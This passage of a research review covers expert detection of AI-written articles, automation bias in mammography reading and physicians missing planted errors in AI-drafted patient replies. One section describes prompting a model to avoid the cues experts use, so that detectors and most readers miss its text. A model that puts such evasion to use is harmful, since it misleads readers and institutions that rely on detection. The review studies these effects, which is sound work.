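| Annotator 1 | 29 / 1 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 29 / 2 | 27 / 7 |
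| Annotator 2 | 29 / 0 | 24 / 9 | 26 / 3 | 27 / 3 | 26 / 3 |
| Annotator 3 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Annotator 4 | 27 / 2 | 29 / 4 | 30 / 3 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Annotator 5 | 28 / 0 | 28 / 2 | 28 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Majority vote | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 29 / 0 | 30 / 0 |

The five experts made 140 errors in 1,500 judgements, but their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, compared with 12 for the best individual. Voting worked so well because three experts rarely misjudged the same article. Using all five was expensive, at about $14 an article. The vote didn't label any of the 150 human articles as AI-written, but with a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a university checking thousands of essays could accuse many innocent students.

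The experts caught slightly more of GPT-4o's articles after the model paraphrased them sentence by sentence, while the number caught by the detection program Fast-DetectGPT fell from 30 to 17. The experts also mentioned typical AI vocabulary more often, in 88% of their explanations compared with 69.8% for the original articles, perhaps because the same model had done the paraphrasing.

For the "humanised" batch, the researchers asked the experts which signs they looked for and told o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, to avoid those signs. The commercial detector GPTZero caught 14 of these articles, compared with 23 of the ordinary o1-Pro articles. Excluding Annotator 3's results, the number of correct detections by the experts fell only from 114 to 111 out of 120. The experts were less confident, however, and Annotator 1 wrongly flagged seven human articles as AI-written.

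### The cues the experts named

Vocabulary was the most common cue, mentioned in 53.1% of the experts' explanations. The experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". Sentence structure came next, at 35.9%, with cues such as "not only … but also" and lists that always had three items. The experts also pointed to grammar that was too perfect and to vague, cheerful conclusions that repeated the article. One expert complained about the quotations in an AI article, in which "every expert speaks the same way".

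The other annotators looked at some of the same features but misread them. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts recognised particular words. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the human articles contained more mistakes. They were suspicious of a neutral tone, so they flagged many ordinary news articles.

The experts looked for different things. Only Annotator 1 noticed the names that the models used often, although "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Annotators 2 and 3 focused on grammar and lists of three, Annotator 4 on how well the article flowed, and Annotator 5 on whether the quotations sounded natural. These differences probably explain much of the majority vote's success, since an article that lacked one expert's preferred cue could still contain another's.

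Vocabulary was a good cue but caused some false alarms. When experts wrongly flagged human articles as AI-written, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, usually because the writer had used a word such as "delve".

### How Annotator 3 was fooled

Annotator 3 identified 84 of the 90 AI articles in the first three batches, but then only 5 of the 30 written by o1-Pro. In the humanised batch, Annotator 3 labelled only one article as AI-written, and a person had written it.

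Annotator 3 took the contractions and colloquial language in the o1-Pro articles as signs of a human writer. Annotator 3's explanations never mentioned formality for the Claude or paraphrased batches, but 66.7% did for the o1-Pro batch and 83.3% for the humanised one. The belief that AI writes formally had done no harm while the models did write formally, but formality became a less reliable cue with o1-Pro. Jakesch and colleagues had found that ordinary readers also associated contractions with human writers.

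Annotator 3 had no way to notice the problem, because the researchers never told the experts which answers were wrong. Annotator 3's results on the first three batches would have given an editor good reason to hire them, but the editor would then have published 55 of the next 60 AI articles as human work.

### Whether the stated cues caused the judgements

A reader's explanation of a decision may describe how they reached it or give reasons they found afterwards. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises the classic argument by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people have limited insight into what causes their judgements and often explain them with a plausible theory. The explanation is correct if the theory happens to be. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies Brunswik's lens model to language models that judge texts, notes that researchers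 can only infer a person's use of cues from that person's judgements.

Jakesch and colleagues asked readers to explain some of their judgements about whether AI had written a profile, then measured which features of the texts predicted the readers' answers and which predicted the true source. Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be by AI, but readers were only 8% more likely to call them AI-written. Readers were 5% more likely to suspect AI when a profile had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be by AI. They also took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but neither was related to the source. A rule based only on repetition and nonsense would have been right 58.8% of the time, so the readers had valid cues but mixed them with misleading ones.

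Jakesch and colleagues then selected AI-written profiles with features that readers associated with human writing. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written, so the features could influence readers' answers. But the measured features predicted only 57.6% of readers' judgements, which left most of what readers did unexplained.

Readers may also describe an impression correctly without knowing what produced it. Chen and colleagues analysed ratings of AI answers by 1,396 people who had first said which qualities mattered to them. People who valued a quality tended to prefer models that other users saw as strong in it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on a measure of that quality taken directly from the text. Similarly, an expert who says that the quotations feel fake may be right about the impression without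 being able to identify its cause.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot, and about half were warned that detection software would scan their work. Judges who compared pairs of these texts picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, although no measured feature differed between the groups. The judges may have noticed something that the measurements missed, but with so few writers, one or two distinctive styles could also have produced the result.

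Researchers can test whether a cue affects a judgement by changing the cue and seeing whether the judgement changes. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) did this with AI models acting as detectors in *Frontier models need only one text*. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. When it used this argument on AI-written versions of people's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%, so the dates seemed to be misleading it. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 texts to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the test without changes, so the dates had evidently not caused the verdicts. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed 30 of its verdicts about who had supplied the ideas.

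Annotator 3's explanations also don't show whether informality caused the errors. Annotator 3 may have felt that the articles were human for some other reason and then named the most obvious human-looking feature. To find out, someone would have to remove the contractions from the o1-Pro articles and ask Annotator 3 to judge them again.

Russell and colleagues came closest to such a test with the humanised batch. The other four experts caught nearly as many articles as before, so they probably didn't depend on any single item in their lists. Some clues remained, and the experts noticed new ones, such as the frequent use of titles like "Dr." and "Prof." before people's names.

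### The cues as a written guide

Russell and colleagues combined the experts' lists into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o as instructions for detecting AI text. The share of AI articles it caught rose from 71.3% to 76.0%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 6.7% to 8.7%. Its ability to distinguish AI from human articles (d′) stayed at about 2.1, so the guidebook seems only to have made it more likely to flag articles of either kind. With the guidebook, OpenAI's o1 model caught only 9 of 30 articles written by Claude, down from 20 without it.

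With the guidebook, GPT-4o caught only one of the 30 humanised articles, which o1-Pro had written to evade a detector following that guidebook. The experts who had supplied the rules still recognised most of those articles, so they may have known more than they wrote down. But GPT-4o may also have applied the guidebook badly. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly identified who had written a text's prose only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% with a simple prompt and no guidebook.

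Nobody in the Russell study gave the guidebook to inexperienced people. The three kinds of training in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* did not reliably improve accuracy across all the types of text. Training with examples did help readers catch more AI text and pay more attention to content. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) trained a detector, partly on the Russell experts' comments, to highlight suspicious passages and explain why they are suspicious. They suggest that people could learn from these explanations but did not test this.

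### Where the experts' skill came from

The experts had no training in detection and received no feedback during the study, although feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. They may have received it earlier at work. People who edit AI drafts for a living know where each draft came from, so each job gives them a labelled example. Over months, they could learn which phrases recur in AI drafts without trying to learn detection.

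Using AI often is probably not enough to learn to recognize its writing. One of the unsuccessful annotators used AI models every day but worked in finance and operations. Writing experience probably isn't enough either, since the other three all did some writing or editing for a living. Of the ten candidates who had edited AI text, only four qualified as experts. Practice with AI drafts may be necessary, but talent or close attention must matter too.

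Having used a particular model did not clearly help experts detect its writing. Annotator 2, who had never used Claude, had the most trouble with its articles, but three other experts who hadn't used it caught at least 29 of the 30. Annotator 5, the only one who had used it, caught 28.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feedback by showing 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time and improved as they went on, while those who learned the answers only at the end were right 55.4% of the time and did not improve. How often people used AI did not predict their accuracy in either group.

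Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without it, readers who were completely certain were right less than half the time, and a few were wrong so consistently that they were probably following a mistaken rule. Many seem to have assumed that the text that was easier to read was written by a human. Readers who received feedback relied less on that assumption, and their most confident answers were usually right.

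It isn't clear why feedback worked here but not for Jakesch and colleagues. The Czech readers compared two passages side by side, which makes differences easier to see. They also read text from a later model, whose style may have been easier to learn.

### What happens when the models change

The experts' cues describe how AI models wrote in 2024. Desai and colleagues asked several 2026 models to identify which company's AI wrote a text and explain their answers, then combined the explanations into a profile of each company's style. According to these profiles, OpenAI's models now hedge their claims and admit gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, and Claude's stories end quietly. A reader who looked for invented experts and cheerful conclusions would miss much of this writing. Some old habits remain, such as Gemini's use of the same common names for its characters.

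The profiles describe how one company's models differ from another's, which may not be how AI differs from people. They also include cues that AI detectors notice but human readers may miss. Still, Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including texts by two models newer than itself. A company's style apparently carries over from one model to the next, so some of what a reader has learned should stay useful for a while.

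What a cue indicates can also change while its name stays the same. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) sorts AI detectors' explanations into categories and notes that fluency can count as evidence for either a human or a machine. A guide that just tells readers to consider fluency could therefore stay the same for years while the right conclusion reversed.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Russell experiment with expert readers and 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), where one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, half of them by Claude, without knowing how many were AI-written. The reader got 108 right, mistaking six AI introductions for human and six human ones for AI, and noted whether each decision was based on the structure of the argument, the writing style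 or a guess. So at least one person could still recognise recent AI writing in a familiar kind of text, but a single reader's results are little evidence of how many others could.

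## Reading mammograms with an AI suggestion on the screen

Radiologists who screen mammograms (breast X-rays) look for a few cancers among many normal images. A biopsy or several years of follow-up can later show whether a reading was right, so researchers can score the radiologists' judgements. By Hammond's criteria, radiologists are also likely to use intuition in this task, because a mammogram presents many cues at once and they have to judge them by eye.

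### What radiologists see in half a second

Some radiologists say a mammogram can look bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Research on such impressions goes back to the 1970s. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists X-rays for a fifth of a second each. The radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities.

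*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with 49 breast radiologists. In the basic version, a pair of mammograms appeared for half a second, and then a white outline of the breasts replaced them. The radiologist clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality and rated the case from 0 to 100. Half of the cases had cancer. The researchers chose subtle masses and tissue distortions and left out the more obvious cancers.

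The radiologists' sensitivity (*d′*) was a little above 1. Someone with a *d′* of exactly 1 and no bias toward either answer would catch 69% of the cancers and wrongly flag 31% of the normal cases. In earlier work by the same research group, people without medical training did no better than chance.

The radiologists mostly couldn't say where the abnormality was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks on cancer cases landed in the right area, compared with 18% expected from random clicks. Those who felt more confident that a case was abnormal were no better at locating the abnormality.

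Evans and colleagues then tested what the radiologists were responding to. They paired a left and a right breast from different women, which removed the usual symmetry. Sensitivity fell to 0.66 but stayed above chance. Radiologists could also tell normal cases from the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. Even small patches of lesion-free tissue gave a *d′* of 0.33 to 0.40. When the researchers removed the fine detail from the images, sensitivity dropped from 1.06 to 0.26. The radiologists had apparently learned to recognise a texture that extends well beyond the tumour. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) looked for the same effect in older mammograms that doctors had reported as normal, from women who later turned out to have breast cancer. The 23 radiologists could sometimes sense the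 disease before it was visible.

This is close to pure intuition. A form that asks for the location and shape of each abnormality has no place for it.

Other researchers dispute the claim about location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* cites an earlier experiment by Carrigan and colleagues in which radiologists could both detect and locate a mass after a quarter of a second. The choice of images may explain the difference. *Finding cancer in mammograms* notes that the Evans group used masses and distortions that experts find hard to locate even with unlimited time.

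A glimpse is also much too weak to use alone. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 3 in 1,000 screened women have cancer. With a *d′* of 1 and no bias toward either answer, a radiologist would flag two of those three women and about 300 of the 997 others. First impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists judged the same images on two occasions, seeing each for half a second. Only 13 met the minimum standard for agreeing with their own earlier ratings, and agreement between radiologists was poor, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More time does not seem to strengthen the impression itself. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* compared half a second with unlimited viewing and found no dramatic difference.

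A first glimpse of the mammogram may still add something to a careful reading. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, 19 radiologists judged 60 cases both at a glance and in the normal way. The cancers were difficult ones that one of the two original readers had missed. The paper concludes that a first impression holds evidence that detailed inspection does not capture. A reader could use that impression to decide which images to search again.

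### A simulated AI with planned mistakes

In most of these experiments, the radiologists had only the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The screen also displayed a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The interface included a heat map as well, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

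There was no AI behind the suggestions. The researchers made all of the first ten correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
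| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right and a very experienced one five or six. With correct suggestions, the three experience groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists would reject a wrong suggestion. The least experienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless tests for healthy women.

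The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones. The two effects can't be separated, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and nobody knows how these radiologists would have rated the same images alone. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps and a rating one step off counts as wrong.

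*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, gives further reasons not to apply the figures to hospitals. The researchers set an error rate of 12 in 40, far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. If the inexperienced radiologists had kept the same accuracy rates for when the AI was right and when it was wrong, they would have been right on about 62% of the 40 mammograms at the researchers' error rate, but on about 77% if the AI had been wrong only once in 20. They might not have kept those rates, though, because people who have rarely seen a system fail may be even less prepared for the next failure.

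Receiving advice may matter more than who it comes from. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Dratsch's experiment did not measure first impressions, so it can't show whether the suggestions overrode them. It seems plausible that they sometimes did, because a radiologist with only a vague sense that something is wrong has little basis for rejecting a definite category and a coloured map.

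### Later studies, with real tools and real images

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial AI system instead of a simulated one. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The AI marked suspicious regions and gave each a score of up to 100. The researchers deliberately included many of its mistakes: 14 cancers it had failed to mark and 14 normal cases in which it had marked something.

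On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it. The AI had put no mark where these cancers were, and the readers seem to have taken that as a sign that nothing was there.

Readers did better with AI on the 14 normal cases that it falsely marked, correctly passing 39% of them, up from 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows one such case. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did with it, although the AI had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Perhaps readers took the low scores as reassurance. If so, they were following the AI here too, and its marks were less misleading than the label "false positive" suggests.

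Another possible explanation is that readers began to demand more evidence in the second round, which would explain why they flagged less in both groups of cases. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases a second time. The eye-tracking data don't show which explanation is right. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes stopped 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI, a fall of about 6% that seems too small to account for the loss of nearly half the detections. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers also acknowledged that they tested only one company's software and that their readers had little experience of working with AI.

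Two smaller studies suggest that expertise protects readers from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the blood vessels of the brain. When the AI falsely marked a bulge, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

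Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases, each with a percentage presented as the AI's estimate of the cancer risk. The trainees saw each case once, with either a sensible estimate or a badly wrong one. Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% of those with a wrong one. For advanced trainees, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Advanced trainees' median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale when it was wrong, while early-stage trainees' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

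Advanced trainees therefore resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. The form of the cases may be the reason. Dusunceli Atman and her colleagues described the findings in words instead of showing images, so the trainees had explicit features and a standard scale for classifying them, and anyone who knew the rules could check the AI's number against them. A radiologist looking at an image must first decide whether a faint shadow is a finding at all. The AI's errors were also large, at least 33 percentage points away from the sensible estimate, which made them easier to notice.

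All these studies contain far more AI errors than would occur in a clinic. Results are better with more ordinary material. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling which cases had cancer when they used AI, though the gain was limited. *An additional set of eyes*, Healthcare in Europe's news report on the study, adds that 12 radiologists took part and that sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly differ with AI.

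The largest test is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Readers can therefore miss some cancers because the AI didn't flag them and still find more overall, if the AI draws their attention to enough others.

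### Whether a fixed procedure helps

If readers search less well when the AI flags nothing, a fixed procedure might help them search properly. Radiology textbooks recommend systematic viewing, which means inspecting every part of an image in a set order. In 2016, Ellen Kok and colleagues tested this advice in *Systematic viewing in radiology* by tracking the eye movements of students, trainees and radiologists as they read chest X-rays without AI. The radiologists viewed the images more systematically than the students, but people who looked at more of the image did not make better diagnoses.

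Kok and her colleagues then trained 75 students to view the parts of an image in a fixed order, to cover the whole image in any order, or to view it without a system. Students who learned the fixed order did no better than those who learned no system, and those told to cover everything did worst. Students with a viewing order know where to look, but if they don't know what a lesion looks like, they can look straight at one and move on. The radiologists' orderly habits probably resulted from their skill more than they caused it.

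Checklists have worked better for reading electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013), Matthew Sibbald and colleagues had 15 experts interpret 18 recordings under several conditions. When asked to check an interpretation they had already made, the experts corrected about three errors in every ten recordings with a checklist and almost none without one. The checklist listed the features to check, and the experts could form their first interpretation in their usual way.

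In a later experiment by Sibbald's group, 44 clinicians checked their readings of ten recordings against a list. Beginners gained most, but experts also found and fixed mistakes. It made no difference whether the clinicians said they had reached their first reading by intuition or by analysis. In a third experiment, doctors in training listened for faulty heart valves on a simulator. The checklist improved their diagnoses only if they could examine the simulator again, much as the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* needed its lookups.

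The content of a checklist seems to matter more than having one. Some checklists direct attention to particular features. For example, *Why we still miss breast cancers* notes that 9% to 38% of breast cancers can appear in only one of the two standard views, where radiologists may dismiss them as normal tissue. It advises further imaging whenever a finding appears in only one view. A radiologist can turn that advice into a yes-or-no question on a checklist, "Does any finding appear in only one view?"

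Other lists contain only general prompts to reconsider, such as "What else could this be?" or "Could I be biased?" Sánchez finds little support for the assumption behind them, that doctors make mistakes because they think too fast. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do, and measures aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results. A doctor who doesn't know that a cancer can be hidden in one view won't learn it from a prompt to reconsider. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Justine Staal and colleagues pooled experiments on tools meant to improve diagnostic reasoning, including checklists, and found only a small average improvement.

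General knowledge about AI may have similar limits. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The course did not prevent this effect, and the trial can't show whether it reduced it because there was no untrained group.

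None of these checklist experiments involved an AI suggestion, but their results give a reason to prefer a specific item, such as "search the regions that the AI has not marked", to a reminder that the AI can be wrong. The same goes for some of the safeguards that Dratsch proposed in the RSNA release, which included displaying the AI's confidence. A low confidence score can help a reader dismiss a false mark, as may have happened in the study by Taib and colleagues, but it can't help with a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

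### Judging before or after the suggestion

A reader who looks at the AI's answer first no longer has an independent judgement to compare with it. One such effect is anchoring, in which people start from the information they have received and stop adjusting once they are satisfied, often too soon. In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) studied anchoring in radiologists who had diagnostic information before they read a mammogram, and concluded that such information can lead radiologists to overlook cancers. A first impression is especially vulnerable, because a reader who hasn't written it down can't easily tell afterwards whether they ever had it.

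The obvious remedy is to reverse the order. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. This is his opinion, and he offers no experiment comparing the two orders.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had nineteen veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays of animals with help from an AI. Some saw its findings from the start, and others had to enter a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful. Entering a provisional answer did not make the work take longer.

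Judging first therefore seems to protect readers from bad advice partly by making them resist all advice. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, so their first judgement can become the anchor. The study by Taib and colleagues doesn't help to decide between the orders, because its readers first judged every case without the AI's marks, then read each one afresh six weeks later with the marks on the screen.

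Which order is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it is right in 95 of 100 cases. If judging first lowers readers' accuracy by one percentage point on those 95, it has to raise their accuracy by 19 points on the other five to make up for the loss. At the AI error rate in Dratsch's study, 12 in 40, a gain of just over two points would be enough. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so a department that fears missed cancers most would want to count those separately.

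Whatever its effect on accuracy, recording the reader's answer both before and after the AI's suggestion also lets the department count how often the suggestion changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often it did the opposite. Pesapane recommends a simpler version, a one-line note every time the radiologist overrules the AI or defers to it. After a year, he argues, the notes would show where the tool fails on that department's own patients.

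## Doctors checking patient messages drafted by AI

Many American patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure messaging service linked to their medical record. The messages take so much of doctors' time that some health systems now have an AI model draft the replies. The doctor can send the draft as it stands, edit it or write a new reply. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use AI to help with doctors' inboxes.

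A doctor checking an AI-drafted reply reviews the text that the patient will receive, so any fault the doctor leaves in reaches the patient. A radiologist who sees an AI suggestion, by contrast, still produces the reading.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well doctors catch such faults. In a simulated exercise, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Fourteen of the drafts were sound. The other four contained these errors:

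- a misspelt medicine;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no warning about urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- no warning about diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, which the draft treated as a stomach bug.

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that happens when the body has too little insulin. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so people can mistake it for an infection.

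Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 physicians missed each error, and that on average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis error, so about 13 must have missed each of the other three to produce that average.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 failed to deal with each error. Four to eight physicians therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful review would have counted them as careful.

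The researchers scored the messages the physicians sent, so a physician who noticed the misspelling but left it in because the patient would understand it counts as having missed it. The miss rates also don't show how often the physicians rewrote sound drafts unnecessarily.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% considered the drafts safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. Nineteen of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one message with an error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe were among them. Their opinion is understandable, because most of the drafts were sound and nobody had yet told them about the errors.

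### Errors of omission

The four errors differ in where a reviewer could find the evidence:

| Error | Physicians who missed it | Evidence of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt medicine | About 13 | A word in the draft |
| Outdated vaccination advice | About 13 | A statement in the draft, compared with current guidance |
| Possible blood clot | About 13 | Symptoms in the patient's message |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 15 | Symptoms in the message about the child |

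An omission is hard to spot because nothing in the draft points to it. The reply about the child gave general advice on stomach viruses, and a doctor could check every sentence of such a reply and find nothing false. To notice the missing warning, the doctor has to work out from the patient's message what a good reply would contain, then compare the draft with that. Reading the draft first can anchor the doctor on its diagnosis, and Biro and colleagues suggest that some physicians stopped considering other diagnoses for this reason.

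But the lack of a cue can't be the whole explanation, because about 13 physicians also missed the misspelt medicine, which was visible in the text. With 20 physicians and one example of each error, a difference of two misses doesn't show that omissions are harder to catch.

A checklist could help doctors notice omissions. For example, they couldn't tick "Does the reply say which symptoms need urgent care?" if that warning were missing. Another item could require the doctor to name the most dangerous condition that would explain the patient's symptoms, which means diagnosing before approving the reply. In experiments on diagnosis, checklists of specific features worked better than general reminders to reconsider. Biro and colleagues did not test a checklist, so it is unknown how many of these errors one would have caught.

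To write such a list, somebody has to know what AI drafts tend to leave out. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied this at Dartmouth College. They worked with 13 primary care physicians and nurses to define eight kinds of content in replies to patients, then counted how often each kind appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts by three small AI models. These figures are for models without any special instructions or training for the task:

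| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Plans for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 18% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

The models gave explanations and recommendations where clinicians would often have asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require her to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

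A useful checklist item would therefore be "Does the patient need to answer a question before anyone can advise them?" But the table may overstate how often clinicians ask questions in ordinary work, because many of the replies came from paid clinicians who wrote with the eight kinds of content in front of them. Larger models may also behave differently.

A checklist item about what to do if things get worse would be more controversial. When three clinicians answered the same messages, they rarely agreed on when to include such advice. Some said its benefits don't outweigh the burden it places on patients. A checklist that required this advice in every reply would make these clinicians reject drafts they consider sound.

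### Rare faults and declining attention

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most drafts were sound. People are known to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and to miss more the longer they keep watch.

The first is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare, since "no" was nearly always the right answer.

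Experts also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test mammograms into the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where few patients have cancer. Radiologists there missed 30% of the test cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

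Later work by Wolfe's group found that rarity affects people's criterion much more than their sensitivity. A reviewer who rarely meets a faulty draft may therefore still be able to recognise one but need a stronger sign before stopping to look.

The classic experiment on declining attention was prompted by the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch for faint signals for hours. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer made a double step, and the watcher had to press a key in response. People missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

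Neither effect explains the physicians' result well. Errors weren't very rare in their exercise, appearing in four of the 18 drafts (22%). In the Wolfe experiment, reducing targets from one in every two pictures to one in ten raised misses by nine percentage points, whereas the physicians missed two thirds of the errors. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but rarity probably accounts for only a small part of the physicians' misses. Reviewing 18 messages is also shorter and more varied than watching a pointer for two hours.

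The experiment could not test either explanation directly. The researchers would have had to give some physicians more faulty drafts than others to measure the effect of rarity, and place the same error early for some and late for others to measure a decline in attention.

No physicians answered the same messages without drafts, so the miss rates show how often mistakes got through the review but not how many of them the AI caused. Some of the 20 physicians, for example, may not have known the current vaccination guidance and would have given the old advice anyway.

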